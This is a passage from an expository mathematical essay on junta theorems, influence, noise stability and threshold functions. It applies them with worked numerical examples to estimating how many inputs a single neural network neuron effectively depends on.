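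No small group of voters predicts the result well. Someone who reads the votes of whole tribes, and answers "no" unless one of those tribes is unanimous, must read 524 of the 710 tribes, or 5,240 votes, to be right 90% of the time. Reading nine of the ten votes in every tribe is worse, since the best guess from those 6,390 votes is wrong about 25% of the time.

Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved in 1988 that some input always has influence at least of the order of $\tfrac{\log n}{n}$ times the variance, as Eldan and colleagues state the result. In the tribes function, every input has influence of that order, so influence cannot be spread much more thinly than it is there.

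The factor $1/\varepsilon$ in the exponent is also necessary. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* notes that Friedgut gave functions that require $2^{\Omega(I/\varepsilon)}$ variables, where $\Omega$ means at least a constant multiple. To see why, suppose we add three voters to the tribes function and let the tribes decide only when all three vote "yes", with the answer being "no" otherwise. The tribes now matter in one vote out of eight, which reduces the total influence to about 1.24. Always answering "no" is right 94% of the time, but being right 99% of the time by reading whole tribes still requires around 5,600 voters.

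### Noise stability

Low total influence is sufficient but not necessary for a function to be close to a junta. For example, a unit with 1,000 inputs might copy $x_1$ unless seven particular inputs are all "yes", in which case it outputs the parity of all the others. This exception applies to one input combination in 128, and even then the parity equals $x_1$ half the time, so $x_1$ alone matches the unit's output for 99.6% of input combinations. The total influence is still about 8.8, because nearly 1,000 inputs are decisive when the exception applies.

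Noise stability is less sensitive to such exceptions. Draw a random input $x$, then redraw each of its values independently with a small probability $\lambda$ to get a second input $y$. The function is noise stable if $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are usually the same. In terms of the expansion,

$$\Pr[f(x) \ne f(y)] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \sum_S (1-\lambda)^{|S|} \hat f(S)^2.$$

If a function has a lot of weight on terms with more than $1/\lambda$ variables, its output therefore changes often. When $\lambda$ is 1%, a pure copy changes 0.5% of the time, the unit with the exception a little under 1%, and a parity of 1,000 inputs almost half the time. The probability of a change is easy to estimate, unlike maximum sensitivity or degree. If the output changes about 5% of the time, 10,000 random pairs are enough to estimate this probability to within about half a percentage point.

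Majority shows how stable a function can be without being close to a junta. With very many voters, redrawing 1% of the votes changes the result about 4.5% of the time, and redrawing 0.01% changes it about 0.45%. Reducing the redrawn fraction $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the probability of a change by a factor of 10 for majority, but by a factor of 100 for a function that copies one input.

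Jean Bourgain proved that functions noticeably more stable than majority are close to juntas. In the version that Kindler and Safra quote, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ above zero there is a constant $c$ such that if the terms with more than $k$ variables have total weight below

$$c\,k^{-1/2-\eta},$$

then some function of at most $k\,10^k$ variables agrees with $f$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For majority this weight falls like $k^{-1/2}$, so it narrowly fails the condition. The theorem is hard to use as a test, because it does not give the value of $c$, and for $k = 10$ it already allows $10^{11}$ variables.

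Kindler and Safra's own theorem needs the weight to fall somewhat faster than $1/k$, but it also covers inputs that take one value more often than the other. *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2024) restates it as an approximate version of the limit by degree from the previous section. If a Boolean function is within mean squared error $\varepsilon$ of a polynomial of degree $d$, then some function of $2^{O(d)}$ inputs agrees with the Boolean function on all but a fraction $O(\varepsilon)$ of input settings.

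Eldan and colleagues keep sensitivity but average it differently. Friedgut's theorem requires the average of the sensitivity $s(x)$ to be small. They show that the average of $s(x)^p$ is enough, for any fixed power $p$ above 1/2 and up to 1. If this average is $A$, the junta needs at most

$$2^{C(A/\varepsilon)^{1/p}}$$

variables, where $C$ depends on how close $p$ may come to 1/2. Powers below 1 give less importance to rare points at which very many inputs are decisive. For the unit with the exception, the average is 8.8 with $p = 1$ but only about 2.4 with $p = 3/4$.

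The power 1/2 itself is not enough, again because of majority. Among 1,001 voters, 501 are decisive in about 5% of votes and none in the rest, so the average of $\sqrt{s(x)}$ is 1.13. The average is still 1.13 with a million voters, although no small group of voters predicts the result well. The tribes function shows that the exponent in their limit is the best possible for every power they allow.

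### Inputs that are rarely on

Fair coins are a poor model of learned features, because most features are off in any given text. A more realistic but still simple model lets each feature be on independently with a small probability $p$. Under this model, flipping a feature from off to on as often as from on to off would overstate how often it is on, so the usual definition of influence redraws the feature from its own distribution and measures how often the output changes. With fair coins, this gives half the earlier value.

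O'Donnell states a version of Friedgut's theorem for any independent inputs with finitely many values. The number of variables becomes $(1/\lambda)^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$, where $\lambda$ is now the smallest probability of any value. For features that are on in one of every 1,000 texts, the base of the exponential is 1,000 instead of 2.

The deterioration comes from hypercontractivity. A feature that is on with probability 0.001, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, has a value of about 32 when on and $-0.03$ when off. The average of its fourth power is about 1,000, compared with 1 for a fair coin. A single input is therefore already spiky, so low degree no longer rules out spikes. Kindler and Safra's theorem has the same problem. Dinur and colleagues give its limit for degree $d$ as on the order of $1/p^{4d}$ variables. Ignoring the constant, this is 256 for degree 2 and fair coins,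 and $10^{24}$ for degree 2 when $p$ is 0.001.

A better proof could not restore the old conclusion, because it is false for rare inputs. Consider again the unit that switches on when a text mentions any of 5,000 cities, and let each city feature be on independently in one text out of 5,000. On average one feature is on, and the unit is on in 63% of texts. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, use this kind of OR as their example. Its total influence, measured by redrawing, is $2(1-1/n)^n$, which is about 0.74 however large $n$ is. But to match this unit 90% of the time, one needs 3,798 of the 5,000 features. (With fair coins, the unit would practically always be on, and no features would be needed at all.)

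For any text in which the unit is on, one active feature fully explains why. Dinur and colleagues prove a theorem about this difference between local and global dependence. If each input is on with probability $p$ and a Boolean function is within mean squared error $\varepsilon$ of a polynomial of degree $d$, then the function agrees with what they call a sparse junta, rounded to 0 or 1, on all but a fraction $O(\varepsilon)$ of input settings.

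A sparse junta is a polynomial in the 0/1 inputs with at most $C/p^e$ terms of each size $e$, where $C$ depends only on $d$. A similar limit applies to the number of terms containing any given set of inputs. A term with $e$ inputs is non-zero only if all of them are on, which has probability $p^e$, so the average number of non-zero terms of each size is at most $C$. With $p = 0.001$ and degree 2, the polynomial could have up to $1{,}000C$ terms with one input and $1{,}000{,}000C$ terms with two, but only a few would be non-zero for a typical setting of the inputs.

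The degree 1 case can be described completely. Dinur and colleagues cite an earlier result by Filmus that every function close to degree 1 is close to an OR of at most $C\sqrt\varepsilon/p$ inputs, to a single input, or to the opposite of one of these. An OR of 500 of the city features shows why so many inputs are possible. It equals the sum of the 500 features unless two or more are on, which happens in about 0.5% of texts. This OR is therefore very close to a polynomial of degree 1, yet matching it 99% of the time takes about 445 of the 500 features.

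Their proof avoids the weak form of hypercontractivity by reducing the problem to fair coins. It selects a random subset of the inputs, including each with probability $2p$, and sets the rest to zero. The selected inputs are then fair coins, so overall each input is still on with probability $p$. The ordinary theorem shows that the function is close to a junta on most of these subsets. Different subsets give different juntas, but they mostly agree where they overlap, and a majority vote over the subsets determines each coefficient of the combined polynomial.

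For units that are rarely on, high overall agreement is also too easy to achieve. The OR of 500 features is off in 90.5% of texts, so a constant "off" matches it that often while missing every text that mentions one of the 500 cities. Dinur and colleagues prove that the functions in their theorem all become nearly constant when $\varepsilon$ and $p$ are both small. The share of the unit's activations that an approximation catches is a more informative measure. For this OR, catching 90% of them takes about 450 of the 500 features.

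Other results replace the assumption of low degree with low total influence. Liu and Meng describe a theorem by Hamed Hatami from 2012, in which the approximating function reads different inputs on different occasions and only the average number it reads has a limit. Their own preprint claims to prove a conjecture that Friedgut made in 1999 about functions whose output never switches off when an input switches on. If such a function has total influence $K$, then for small $p$ an OR of ANDs approximates it, and each AND has at most

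$$\exp\left(C(K+1)^2/\varepsilon^2\right)$$

inputs. The OR may contain any number of these ANDs, so the result limits how much is needed to explain a "yes" and not how many inputs matter overall. It has no practical value as a count either. For $K = 1$ and 90% agreement, the exponent is $400C$.

All of these theorems assume that the inputs are independent, and Friedgut's theorem is false without this assumption. Suppose a unit has 2,000 inputs in 1,000 pairs, the two inputs in each pair always have the same value, and the output is the parity of one input from every pair. If we redraw any single input while keeping the others fixed, it must still match its partner, so its value doesn't change. Every influence is therefore zero, but a guess based on 999 of the pairs is right only half the time. Features in real text are seldom exact copies of each other, but when some of them nearly determine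 the others, changing them one at a time can understate their importance for the same reason.

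## When a single threshold unit is close to a function of few inputs

Friedgut's theorem covers all Boolean functions, including many that no single neuron could compute. A threshold unit only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold $\theta$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n - \theta).$$

Mathematicians also call such functions halfspaces, because the points where the sum equals $\theta$ form a flat surface that divides the space of inputs in two. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the weights and the threshold alone determine how many direct inputs one needs to predict the unit's output over all occasions.

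Restricting functions to thresholds of weighted sums already tightens the limit on their exact number of relevant inputs. Ilias Diakonikolas and Rocco Servedio point out in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* that if a threshold function has $r$ relevant inputs, some of them can be fixed so that the function becomes an AND or OR of at least $(r+1)/2$ others. For some setting of the inputs, all of those others are decisive at once. The address function has 1,034 relevant inputs and never more than 11 decisive ones, but a threshold unit with 1,034 relevant inputs must have at least 518 decisive ones for some setting. For the same reason, a threshold function of degree $d$ has at most $2d-1$ relevant inputs, whereas the limit for Boolean functions in general grows exponentially with $d$.

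### Equal weights

With equal weights and a threshold of zero, the unit computes majority. In any voting rule where an extra "yes" vote never changes the result to "no", total influence equals the average number of voters who agree with the result minus the average number who disagree. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) use this fact to derive the total influence of majority, which is the average winning margin. The sum of $n$ fair $\pm1$ coins is approximately normal with standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so the average margin is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or about 80 votes when there are 10,000 voters. No threshold function with the same number of inputs has a larger total influence.

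Now suppose somebody reads $k$ of the $n$ votes and guesses that their majority is the overall majority. The partial sum and the full sum are both roughly normal, with correlation $\sqrt{k/n}$. Two normal quantities with correlation $\rho$ behave like the components of a random point in the plane along two directions at an angle of $\arccos\rho$, and their signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This is Sheppard's formula, and it gives

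$$\Pr[\text{the guess is right}] \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 10,000 voters, reading 100 votes gives the right answer 53% of the time, and reading 2,500 gives it 67% of the time. Being right 90% of the time requires reading about 9,045 votes.

Majority is nevertheless stable under noise, and every threshold unit is about as stable or more so. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) quotes a theorem by Yuval Peres that if each input flips with a small probability $\delta$, the output of any threshold function changes with probability at most about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt\delta$. Redrawing 1% of the inputs flips 0.5% of them, so the output changes at most about 5.6% of the time whatever the weights are, compared with 4.5% for majority. (The same list includes the conjecture that majority is the least stable threshold function of all. Jain published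 a counterexample in 2017, which *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (2022) cites.)

A unit must be considerably more stable than majority for its stability to imply that it has an important input. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* that if a Boolean function outputs "yes" half the time and no input has much influence, then it is at most negligibly more stable than majority. So a balanced unit that is clearly more stable than majority must have at least one input with substantial influence.

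### Shrinking weights

At the other extreme, suppose each weight is 0.9 times the one before. The squared weights then shrink by a factor of 0.81 at each step, so the first ten inputs account for $1 - 0.81^{10}$, or 88%, of the total squared weight. These ten inputs predict the sign of the sum about 89% of the time. A dozen inputs are enough for 90% agreement and about 33 for 99%, whether the unit has 100 inputs or 10,000. The total influence is only about 3.5.

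These small numbers depend on how steeply the weights fall. With a factor of 0.999, 90% agreement takes about 1,170 inputs.

### The critical index

Most lists of weights lie between these extremes, and the critical index shows where a list changes from one kind to the other. Servedio introduced it in 2007, and *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) still uses it to study how algorithms learn threshold functions. Sort the inputs so that $|w_1| \ge |w_2| \ge \dots$, and let

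$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{w_i^2 + w_{i+1}^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

be the norm of the weights from the $i$-th onwards. For a chosen cutoff $\tau$, the critical index is the first $i$ at which $|w_i| \le \tau\sigma_i$. The inputs before it form the head and the others form the tail. Every weight in the tail is small relative to the norm of the whole tail, so the tail's sum is close to normal. A standard result, the Berry–Esseen theorem, bounds the error in the probability of any interval by $2\tau$.

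With $\tau = 0.1$, majority of 10,000 inputs has no head, because each weight is only 0.01 of the norm. The unit from the first section, with one weight of 1 and 999 weights of 0.03, has a head of one input. The large weight is 0.73 of the full norm, and once it is removed, each other weight is 0.03 of the norm of those left. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before it, every weight is at least 0.43 of the norm of itself and all later weights, so there is no tail.

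According to *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010), every threshold function has a set of inputs, called the head, whose size depends only on the permitted error. Once the head inputs have random values, the remaining function is close either to a constant or to a threshold function with no important input.

If the critical index is large, the head nearly determines the output. Each head weight exceeds $\tau\sigma_i$, so removing it reduces the remaining squared weight by more than a fraction $\tau^2$. With $\tau = 0.1$, if the head contains at least 234 inputs, the first 234 hold more than 90% of the squared weight, however many inputs the unit has. But the head's sum could still be so close to the threshold that a small tail would change the output.

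*Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (2009) proves that the tail rarely changes the output. The proof uses $\log_2(10/\varepsilon)$ inputs from the head, chosen so that each weight is at most a third of the previous one. Any two settings of these inputs then give sums that differ by at least the smallest of their weights. For any values of the other head inputs, at most one setting can make the distance between the head's total and the threshold less than a quarter of that smallest weight, so this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon/10$. Otherwise, the tail can change the output only if its sum is at least $1/(4\varepsilon)$ times its standard deviation, which is very unlikely when $\varepsilon$ is small.

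The proof sets $\tau = \varepsilon$ and requires a head of $8\log^2(10/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, or about 35,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The steeply shrinking weights require only a dozen, so for a real list of weights it is better to calculate the agreement directly.

If the critical index is small, each setting of the head gives the tail a new threshold. The tail almost never changes the output when this threshold is many standard deviations from zero, and it acts like a majority vote when the threshold is close to zero. The unit with 1,000 inputs lies in between, because $x_1$ shifts the threshold by only about one standard deviation of the tail. $x_1$ alone predicts the output correctly 86% of the time, but reaching 90% also requires roughly 700 of the small inputs.

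### Junta theorems for threshold units

Diakonikolas and Servedio proved that every threshold function with total influence $I$ agrees, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with a threshold function of at most

$$I^2 \cdot \mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$$

variables, where $\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ stands for some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. Friedgut's limit for general Boolean functions, $2^{O(I/\varepsilon)}$, is exponential in $I$, whereas the square of a threshold function's total influence never exceeds $n$.

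Their proof keeps the most influential inputs and estimates the tail's weighted sum by random sampling. Each draw picks a tail input with probability proportional to the size of its weight and adds the input's value, with the sign of its weight, to a running total. Scaling the total gives the estimate. If every weight is small and the threshold is zero, a normal approximation shows that about $15I^2$ draws are enough for 90% agreement.

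For threshold functions in general, the constants in the proof are much worse. The power of $1/\varepsilon$ is about 576, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the theorem's limit is at least $10^{576}$ variables. For the unit with 1,000 inputs and total influence 15, Friedgut's theorem gives a tighter limit of $10^{143}$. Applying the polling method directly to this unit, with $x_1$ always kept, gives about 3,300 draws, which is still more than its 1,000 inputs.

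The limit cannot be reduced below the order of $I^2 + 1/\varepsilon^2$. Majority requires the first term, because its $I^2$ is about $0.64n$ and any good approximation needs a fixed share of the $n$ inputs. For the second term, Diakonikolas and Servedio construct a unit that outputs "no" unless its first few inputs are all "yes", and otherwise outputs the majority vote of $1/\varepsilon^2$ other inputs. Its total influence stays bounded, but an approximation with error $\varepsilon$ still has to predict that vote.

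Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues (2012), in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces*, proved a similar theorem for noise. Flip each input with probability $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small and a threshold unit's output changes with probability at most

$$O\left(\varepsilon^{(2-\delta)/(1-\delta)}\sqrt{\delta}\right),$$

then some function of $O\left(\delta^{-2}\log(1/\delta)\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$ inputs agrees with the unit on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of input settings. Bourgain's theorem for general Boolean functions allows $2^{O(1/\delta)}$ inputs, up to a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The proof uses the critical index. A unit without a head is either nearly constant or about as sensitive to noise as majority. If there is a short head and more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its settings leave the output undecided, the tail makes the whole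 unit too sensitive to meet the condition. A long head settles the output by itself.

The condition is much stricter than being more stable than majority. Majority's output changes with probability about $0.64\sqrt\delta$, and the unit's output must change with probability at most of order $\varepsilon^2$ times that. Even a unit that copies a single input may fail the condition, because its output changes with probability $\delta$. If the hidden constant is 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the copying unit meets the condition only when $\delta$ is about 0.0001 or less, and the theorem then allows more than $10^8$ inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues suspect the condition is stronger than necessary.

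### What real weights look like

A researcher can do most of these calculations with a single neuron's incoming weights. Real inputs are not all $\pm1$, so the researcher first multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its input. Sorting the results by magnitude gives the critical index and the share $q$ of the total squared weight that comes from the $k$ largest. If the threshold is zero and no single weight dominates, the weighted sum of those $k$ inputs has the same sign as the full sum with probability about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt q$.

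*Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) explains that the influences are nearly proportional to the weights if no weight is large relative to the norm of the weight vector. But the influences also depend on the threshold. *Adaptivity is exponentially powerful for testing monotonicity of halfspaces* (2017) gives the example $\mathrm{sign}(x_1 + 2)$, in which $x_1$ has all the weight but no influence, because the output is always $+1$.

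Published measurements mostly pool the weights of a whole matrix, so they do not show how the weights of individual neurons are distributed. Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, concluded that the weights of nine trained models are normally distributed. They removed all values more than three standard deviations from the mean, then measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The models' average kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33. A normal distribution cut in the same way has a kurtosis of 2.83, which only one of the nine models matches. The other eight, at 3.02 or more, have somewhat heavier tails.

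Results from research on quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, are similarly mixed. *WaterSIC* (2026) reports that the feed-forward matrices of Llama-2-7B fit a normal distribution almost perfectly, with cumulative distributions that differ by less than 1% in every layer, though a few very large weights would barely affect that measure. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) finds kurtosis between 0.7 and 6.1 above the normal value in Qwen models. In *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026), the attention matrices of OPT-6.7B are close to normal except in the first layer, but those of DeepSeek-7B have long tails throughout. *Learning from Students* (2024) fits the weights of seven language models with Student's t-distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal, and more so with fewer degrees of freedom. The fits have averages of roughly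 6 to 13 degrees of freedom.

The table applies the formulas above to units with 10,000 independent fair-coin inputs and a threshold of zero. The values are normal approximations.

| Distribution of the weights | Total influence | Agreement from the largest 100 | Agreement from the largest 1,000 | Inputs needed for 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 80 | 53% | 60% | 9,045 |
| Normal | 64 | 59% | 73% | about 4,500 |
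| Student's t, 6 degrees of freedom | 60 | 63% | 76% | about 4,000 |
| Each 0.9 times the one before | 3.5 | practically 100% | practically 100% | about 12 |

If individual neurons' weights resemble the pooled weights, the neurons are much closer to majority than to units with steeply shrinking weights. Even with six degrees of freedom, the largest of 10,000 weights is typically only about 8% of the norm, so at a cutoff of 0.1 there is usually no head. Some neurons may still differ, because a few with very concentrated weights among thousands would hardly affect the pooled distribution. Heavy tails in the pooled weights may also come from mixing neurons whose weights have different overall sizes, even if each neuron's own weights are normally distributed.

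### Correlated inputs

The table also assumes independent inputs, and even small correlations can change its numbers greatly. Suppose all 10,000 weights are equal and every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.01. There are so many pairs that the variation shared by the inputs accounts for 99% of the variance of the sum. If the sums are still roughly normal, 100 inputs predict the output 75% of the time instead of 53%, and 1,000 inputs predict it 91% of the time instead of 60%. With the same weights, 90% agreement takes about a tenth as many inputs as it does when the inputs are independent.

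Correlation can also make large weights unimportant. If two inputs nearly always agree and have weights 5 and $-5$, they come first in the sorted list, but their contributions almost always cancel and the smaller weights determine the output.

*Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* shows that a threshold unit outputs "yes" with a probability within $\varepsilon$ of its value under full independence if the inputs in every group of $k$ are independent of one another, where $k$ is of the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. This $k$ is close to the smallest that suffices. Checking only that pairs of inputs are uncorrelated does not establish this level of independence.

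The normal approximation can be inaccurate when inputs are rarely on, even if they are independent. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* extends the dichotomy to other independent inputs with bounded fourth moments. With 10,000 equal weights, the Berry–Esseen bound on the approximation's error is, up to a constant factor, about 1% for fair coins and 32% for features that are each on in one of every 1,000 texts. Only about ten of those features are on at a time, too few for their sum to be reliably close to normal.

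A transformer's residual stream can be rotated freely, so a neuron's weights depend on the choice of coordinates. Quantization researchers use such rotations to bring the distribution of weights closer to normal, since each new weight is a mixture of many old ones. A neuron might therefore depend on a single feature whose direction is spread over 4,096 coordinates. Its weights could look normally distributed, and the method behind the table would then count about 1,850 inputs.

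## Why real-valued activations weaken the argument

Friedgut's theorem and the limits for threshold units apply to outputs with two values. Most neurons in trained networks output a graded number instead, and for such units a low total influence no longer implies closeness to a junta. Suppose a unit has $n$ direct inputs, each an independent fair coin with values $\pm1$, and outputs their normalised sum:

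$$f(x) = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

The plain sum has variance $n$, so $f$ has variance 1. Flipping one input changes $f$ by $2/\sqrt n$. O'Donnell's definition for real-valued functions squares half that change, so each input has influence $1/n$. The total influence is therefore 1 for every $n$.

The best estimate of $f$ from $k$ of its inputs is their sum divided by $\sqrt n$, since the others average zero. The error is the sum of the other $n-k$ inputs divided by $\sqrt n$, and its mean square is $(n-k)/n$. So $k$ inputs explain $k/n$ of the variance, whichever $k$ we choose. If $f$ has a billion inputs, we need 800 million of them to leave 20% unexplained. For a two-valued function with the same total influence, the best calculation in the third section shows that about 2.6 million inputs are enough to leave at most 20% unexplained, however many the function has.

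*Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (2013) credits Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio with observing that Friedgut's theorem fails for real-valued functions.

### Rare large changes and constant small ones

If an input has an influence of 1/10,000 on a two-valued output, flipping that input reverses the output in one of every 10,000 cases and has no effect in the rest. An input can have the same influence on a graded output by changing it slightly in every case. For example, flipping any one input to a normalised sum of 10,000 inputs always changes the sum by 0.02.

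Friedgut's proof needs the first kind of influence, because its hypercontractive step gives no improvement when flipping an input always changes the output by the same small amount. In the normalised sum, each input $i$ appears only in a term with no other variables, so $D_if$ (half the change caused by input $i$) equals $1/\sqrt n$ everywhere, and both sides of the hypercontractive inequality equal $1/n$.

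A weaker statement still holds for real-valued outputs. If we ignore a set of inputs, the mean squared error is at most the sum of their influences, because every dropped term contains at least one ignored input and counts towards that input's influence. For the normalised sum, the error equals this bound. Friedgut's theorem is stronger because it also lets us ignore inputs whose influences have a large total, provided that each influence is small enough.

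Averaging the sensitivity differently does not help either. Eldan and colleagues use the gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each input is flipped. If the output has two values, the gradient's length at a point is the square root of the sensitivity there. For the normalised sum, the gradient has length 1 at every point if each change is halved, so any power of that length also averages 1, however many inputs there are.

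Limiting the output to a fixed range does not restore the theorem. The normalised sum can reach $\sqrt n$, but suppose we clip it to the range from $-1$ to 1. A flip then has an effect only when the sum is inside that range, about 68% of the time, so the total influence falls to 0.68. Yet $k$ inputs still explain at most $k/n$ of the variance, as with any function of the plain sum, because such a function treats all inputs alike. A term with $j$ variables contributes only if all $j$ are among the $k$ inputs we read, and at most a fraction $k/n$ of the terms meet that condition.

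Bounded functions do obey a much weaker law. Irit Dinur, Ehud Friedgut, Guy Kindler and Ryan O'Donnell proved in 2006 that if a function takes values between $-1$ and 1, the total weight of its terms with more than $k$ variables is at least

$$2^{-O(k^2\log k)},$$

unless the function essentially depends on only $2^{O(k)}$ inputs. They also showed that this is nearly the best possible. For two-valued functions, Bourgain's theorem requires that weight to be somewhat below $k^{-1/2}$. If we ignore the constants and take $k = 10$, the two-valued condition is a weight below about 0.3, and the bounded one is a weight below about $10^{-100}$ (with natural exponentials). Nobody could verify the second by testing a unit. Clipping the normalised sum at five standard deviations shows how easily a bounded function can look like a low-degree one. The clipping takes effect about once in 1.7 million cases,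 and terms with more than one variable hold less than a ten-millionth of the variance, yet the function still depends on all its inputs about equally.

### Counting absolute changes

The usual fix is to average half the absolute change in the output when an input is flipped, without squaring it. For outputs of $\pm1$ the two measures agree, because half the absolute change is always 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change either value. For the normalised sum, each input has an absolute influence of $1/\sqrt n$, so the total is $\sqrt n$, or 100 for 10,000 inputs.

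For a weighted sum, the total absolute influence is the sum of the absolute weights. If the sum has variance 1 and this total is $K$, the inputs with the $k$ largest weights leave at most $K^2/k$ of the variance unexplained, because the absolute values of the remaining weights are at most $K/k$ each and at most $K$ in total. When each weight is 0.9 times the one before, $K^2$ is about 19, so the bound guarantees that 190 inputs explain 90% of the variance, although 11 are enough. For the unit in the first section with one large input and 999 small ones, $K^2$ is 505. Its participation ratio was 3.6, although explaining 90% of the variance took 789 inputs.

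Bouyrie (2017), in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models*, extends the junta theorem to real-valued functions with low absolute influence. For fair-coin inputs, if no input can change the output by more than a fixed amount and the total absolute influence is $I$, then some function of at most

$$\exp\left(O\left(\frac{I\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

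inputs has a root mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. Since the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, the exponent is larger than Friedgut's only by the logarithm.

The proof first smooths the function by adding a little noise to all inputs, then averages over the inputs with low influence. Hypercontractivity bounds the error from the averaging by a product of two powers, one of which comes from the sum of the squared absolute influences of the averaged inputs. If each of these influences is at most $\eta$ and they add up to at most $I$, the sum of their squares is at most $\eta I$, which is small for a fixed $I$ when $\eta$ is small enough. In the normalised sum, each absolute influence is small, but $I$ grows as fast as $\eta$ shrinks, so the squares still add up to 1.

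A function with low absolute influence can still depend on many inputs. *Influence as soft sparsity* (Biau, 2026) gives the example of averaging $s$ inputs that are each 0 or 1. Flipping one input changes the average by $1/s$, so the changes add up to 1 for every $s$. But the variance of the average is only $1/(4s)$, so a constant approximates it well when $s$ is large. Biau studies functions with outputs between 0 and 1 that never decrease when an input switches on. For these functions, an input's absolute influence equals the average output when that input is on minus the average when it is off. If the inputs are independent, a researcher can therefore estimate it from recorded activations alone. Squared influence requires the output at both settings of the input with everything else held fixed.

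Inputs that are rarely on also weaken the repair. If 10,000 features are each independently on in one case out of 1,000, a unit that outputs their sum, scaled to variance 1, has a total absolute influence of only about 6.3, now measured by redrawing each feature. But it takes 9,000 of the features to explain 90% of the variance. Bouyrie's general limit accounts for this with a constant $\rho$ that divides the exponent. $\rho$ is 1 for fair coins and about 0.29 for these features, and it falls further as features become rarer.

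### Real-valued inputs

Friedgut's theorem can fail for real-valued inputs even when the output has only two values. Hatami's *Decision trees and influences of variables over product probability spaces* defines an input's influence as the probability that changing it could alter the output when all other inputs are set at random. The paper's counterexample is an address function, in which a single number selects the input that determines the output. Suppose the first input takes one of 1,000 values and selects one of 1,000 other inputs, and the output is "yes" if the selected input is in the upper half of its range. The first input has an influence of almost 1 and the others have 1/1,000 each, so the total is at most 2. But any function that uses 500 or fewer of the inputs disagrees with this one at least a quarter of the time. With more values per input, the total stays at most 2, while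 the number of inputs needed for a good approximation grows without limit.

For any one setting of the inputs, two of them are enough to determine the output. Hatami proved that this is typical. If a two-valued function of independent real inputs has total influence $B$, some decision tree with depth at most $e^{CB/\varepsilon^2}$ agrees with it on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The proof builds the tree by reading the most influential input at each step, given the values already read. Each reading of an input with substantial influence uses up part of the total, so on most paths the tree soon reaches a point where every remaining influence is tiny. By an earlier theorem, a function with low total influence and no influential input is nearly constant, so the tree can stop there. (Hatami's erratum of August 2026 withdraws a different theorem in the paper.)

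The theorem therefore limits local dependence but not global dependence. Attention is comparable in a simplified setting. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) shows that in a very wide attention layer with random weights, each output position copies its value almost entirely from one token. But which token it copies depends on how the scores for all tokens compare, so the computation is not a shallow decision tree.

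The guarantee also fails if we measure influence by how much the output varies rather than by whether it can change at all. Hatami's example is a unit that switches on if any of $n$ inputs is in the top $1/n$ of its range, which is another form of the OR of rare features from the third section. Its total influence by variance is at most 2, but no tree much shallower than $n$ approximates it. By Hatami's first definition, which measures whether the output can change, the total for 5,000 inputs is about 1,840, so the theorem permits a deep tree. But that definition is of little use for graded outputs, because almost any change to an input alters the output slightly, so every relevant input gets an influence of nearly 1.

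A single threshold neuron cannot produce Hatami's counterexample, because raising one of its inputs always pushes the output in the same direction. According to *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009), Dinur and Friedgut observed that the junta theorem holds for increasing functions of real inputs. One can replace each real input with its binary digits. With the other inputs fixed, the output switches on at a single threshold value of the remaining input, so that input's $j$-th digit can matter only if its earlier digits match those of the threshold. The chance of this halves with each digit, so the influences of one input's digits add up to less than 2. *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (2026) uses this argument to prove that for every increasing two-valued function of $n$ real inputs, setting some group of at most $Cn/(\varepsilon\log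 n)$ inputs to one end of their range forces one of the two outputs with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. That would settle a conjecture by Friedgut that Hatami discusses.

Forcing an output is much easier than predicting it. In a majority vote of 10,000, setting 233 votes to "yes" makes the result "yes" about 99% of the time, but reading 233 votes predicts the result only about 55% of the time. Therefore, an experiment that controls a unit through a few of its inputs does not show that the unit usually depends on only those inputs.

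### Directions instead of inputs

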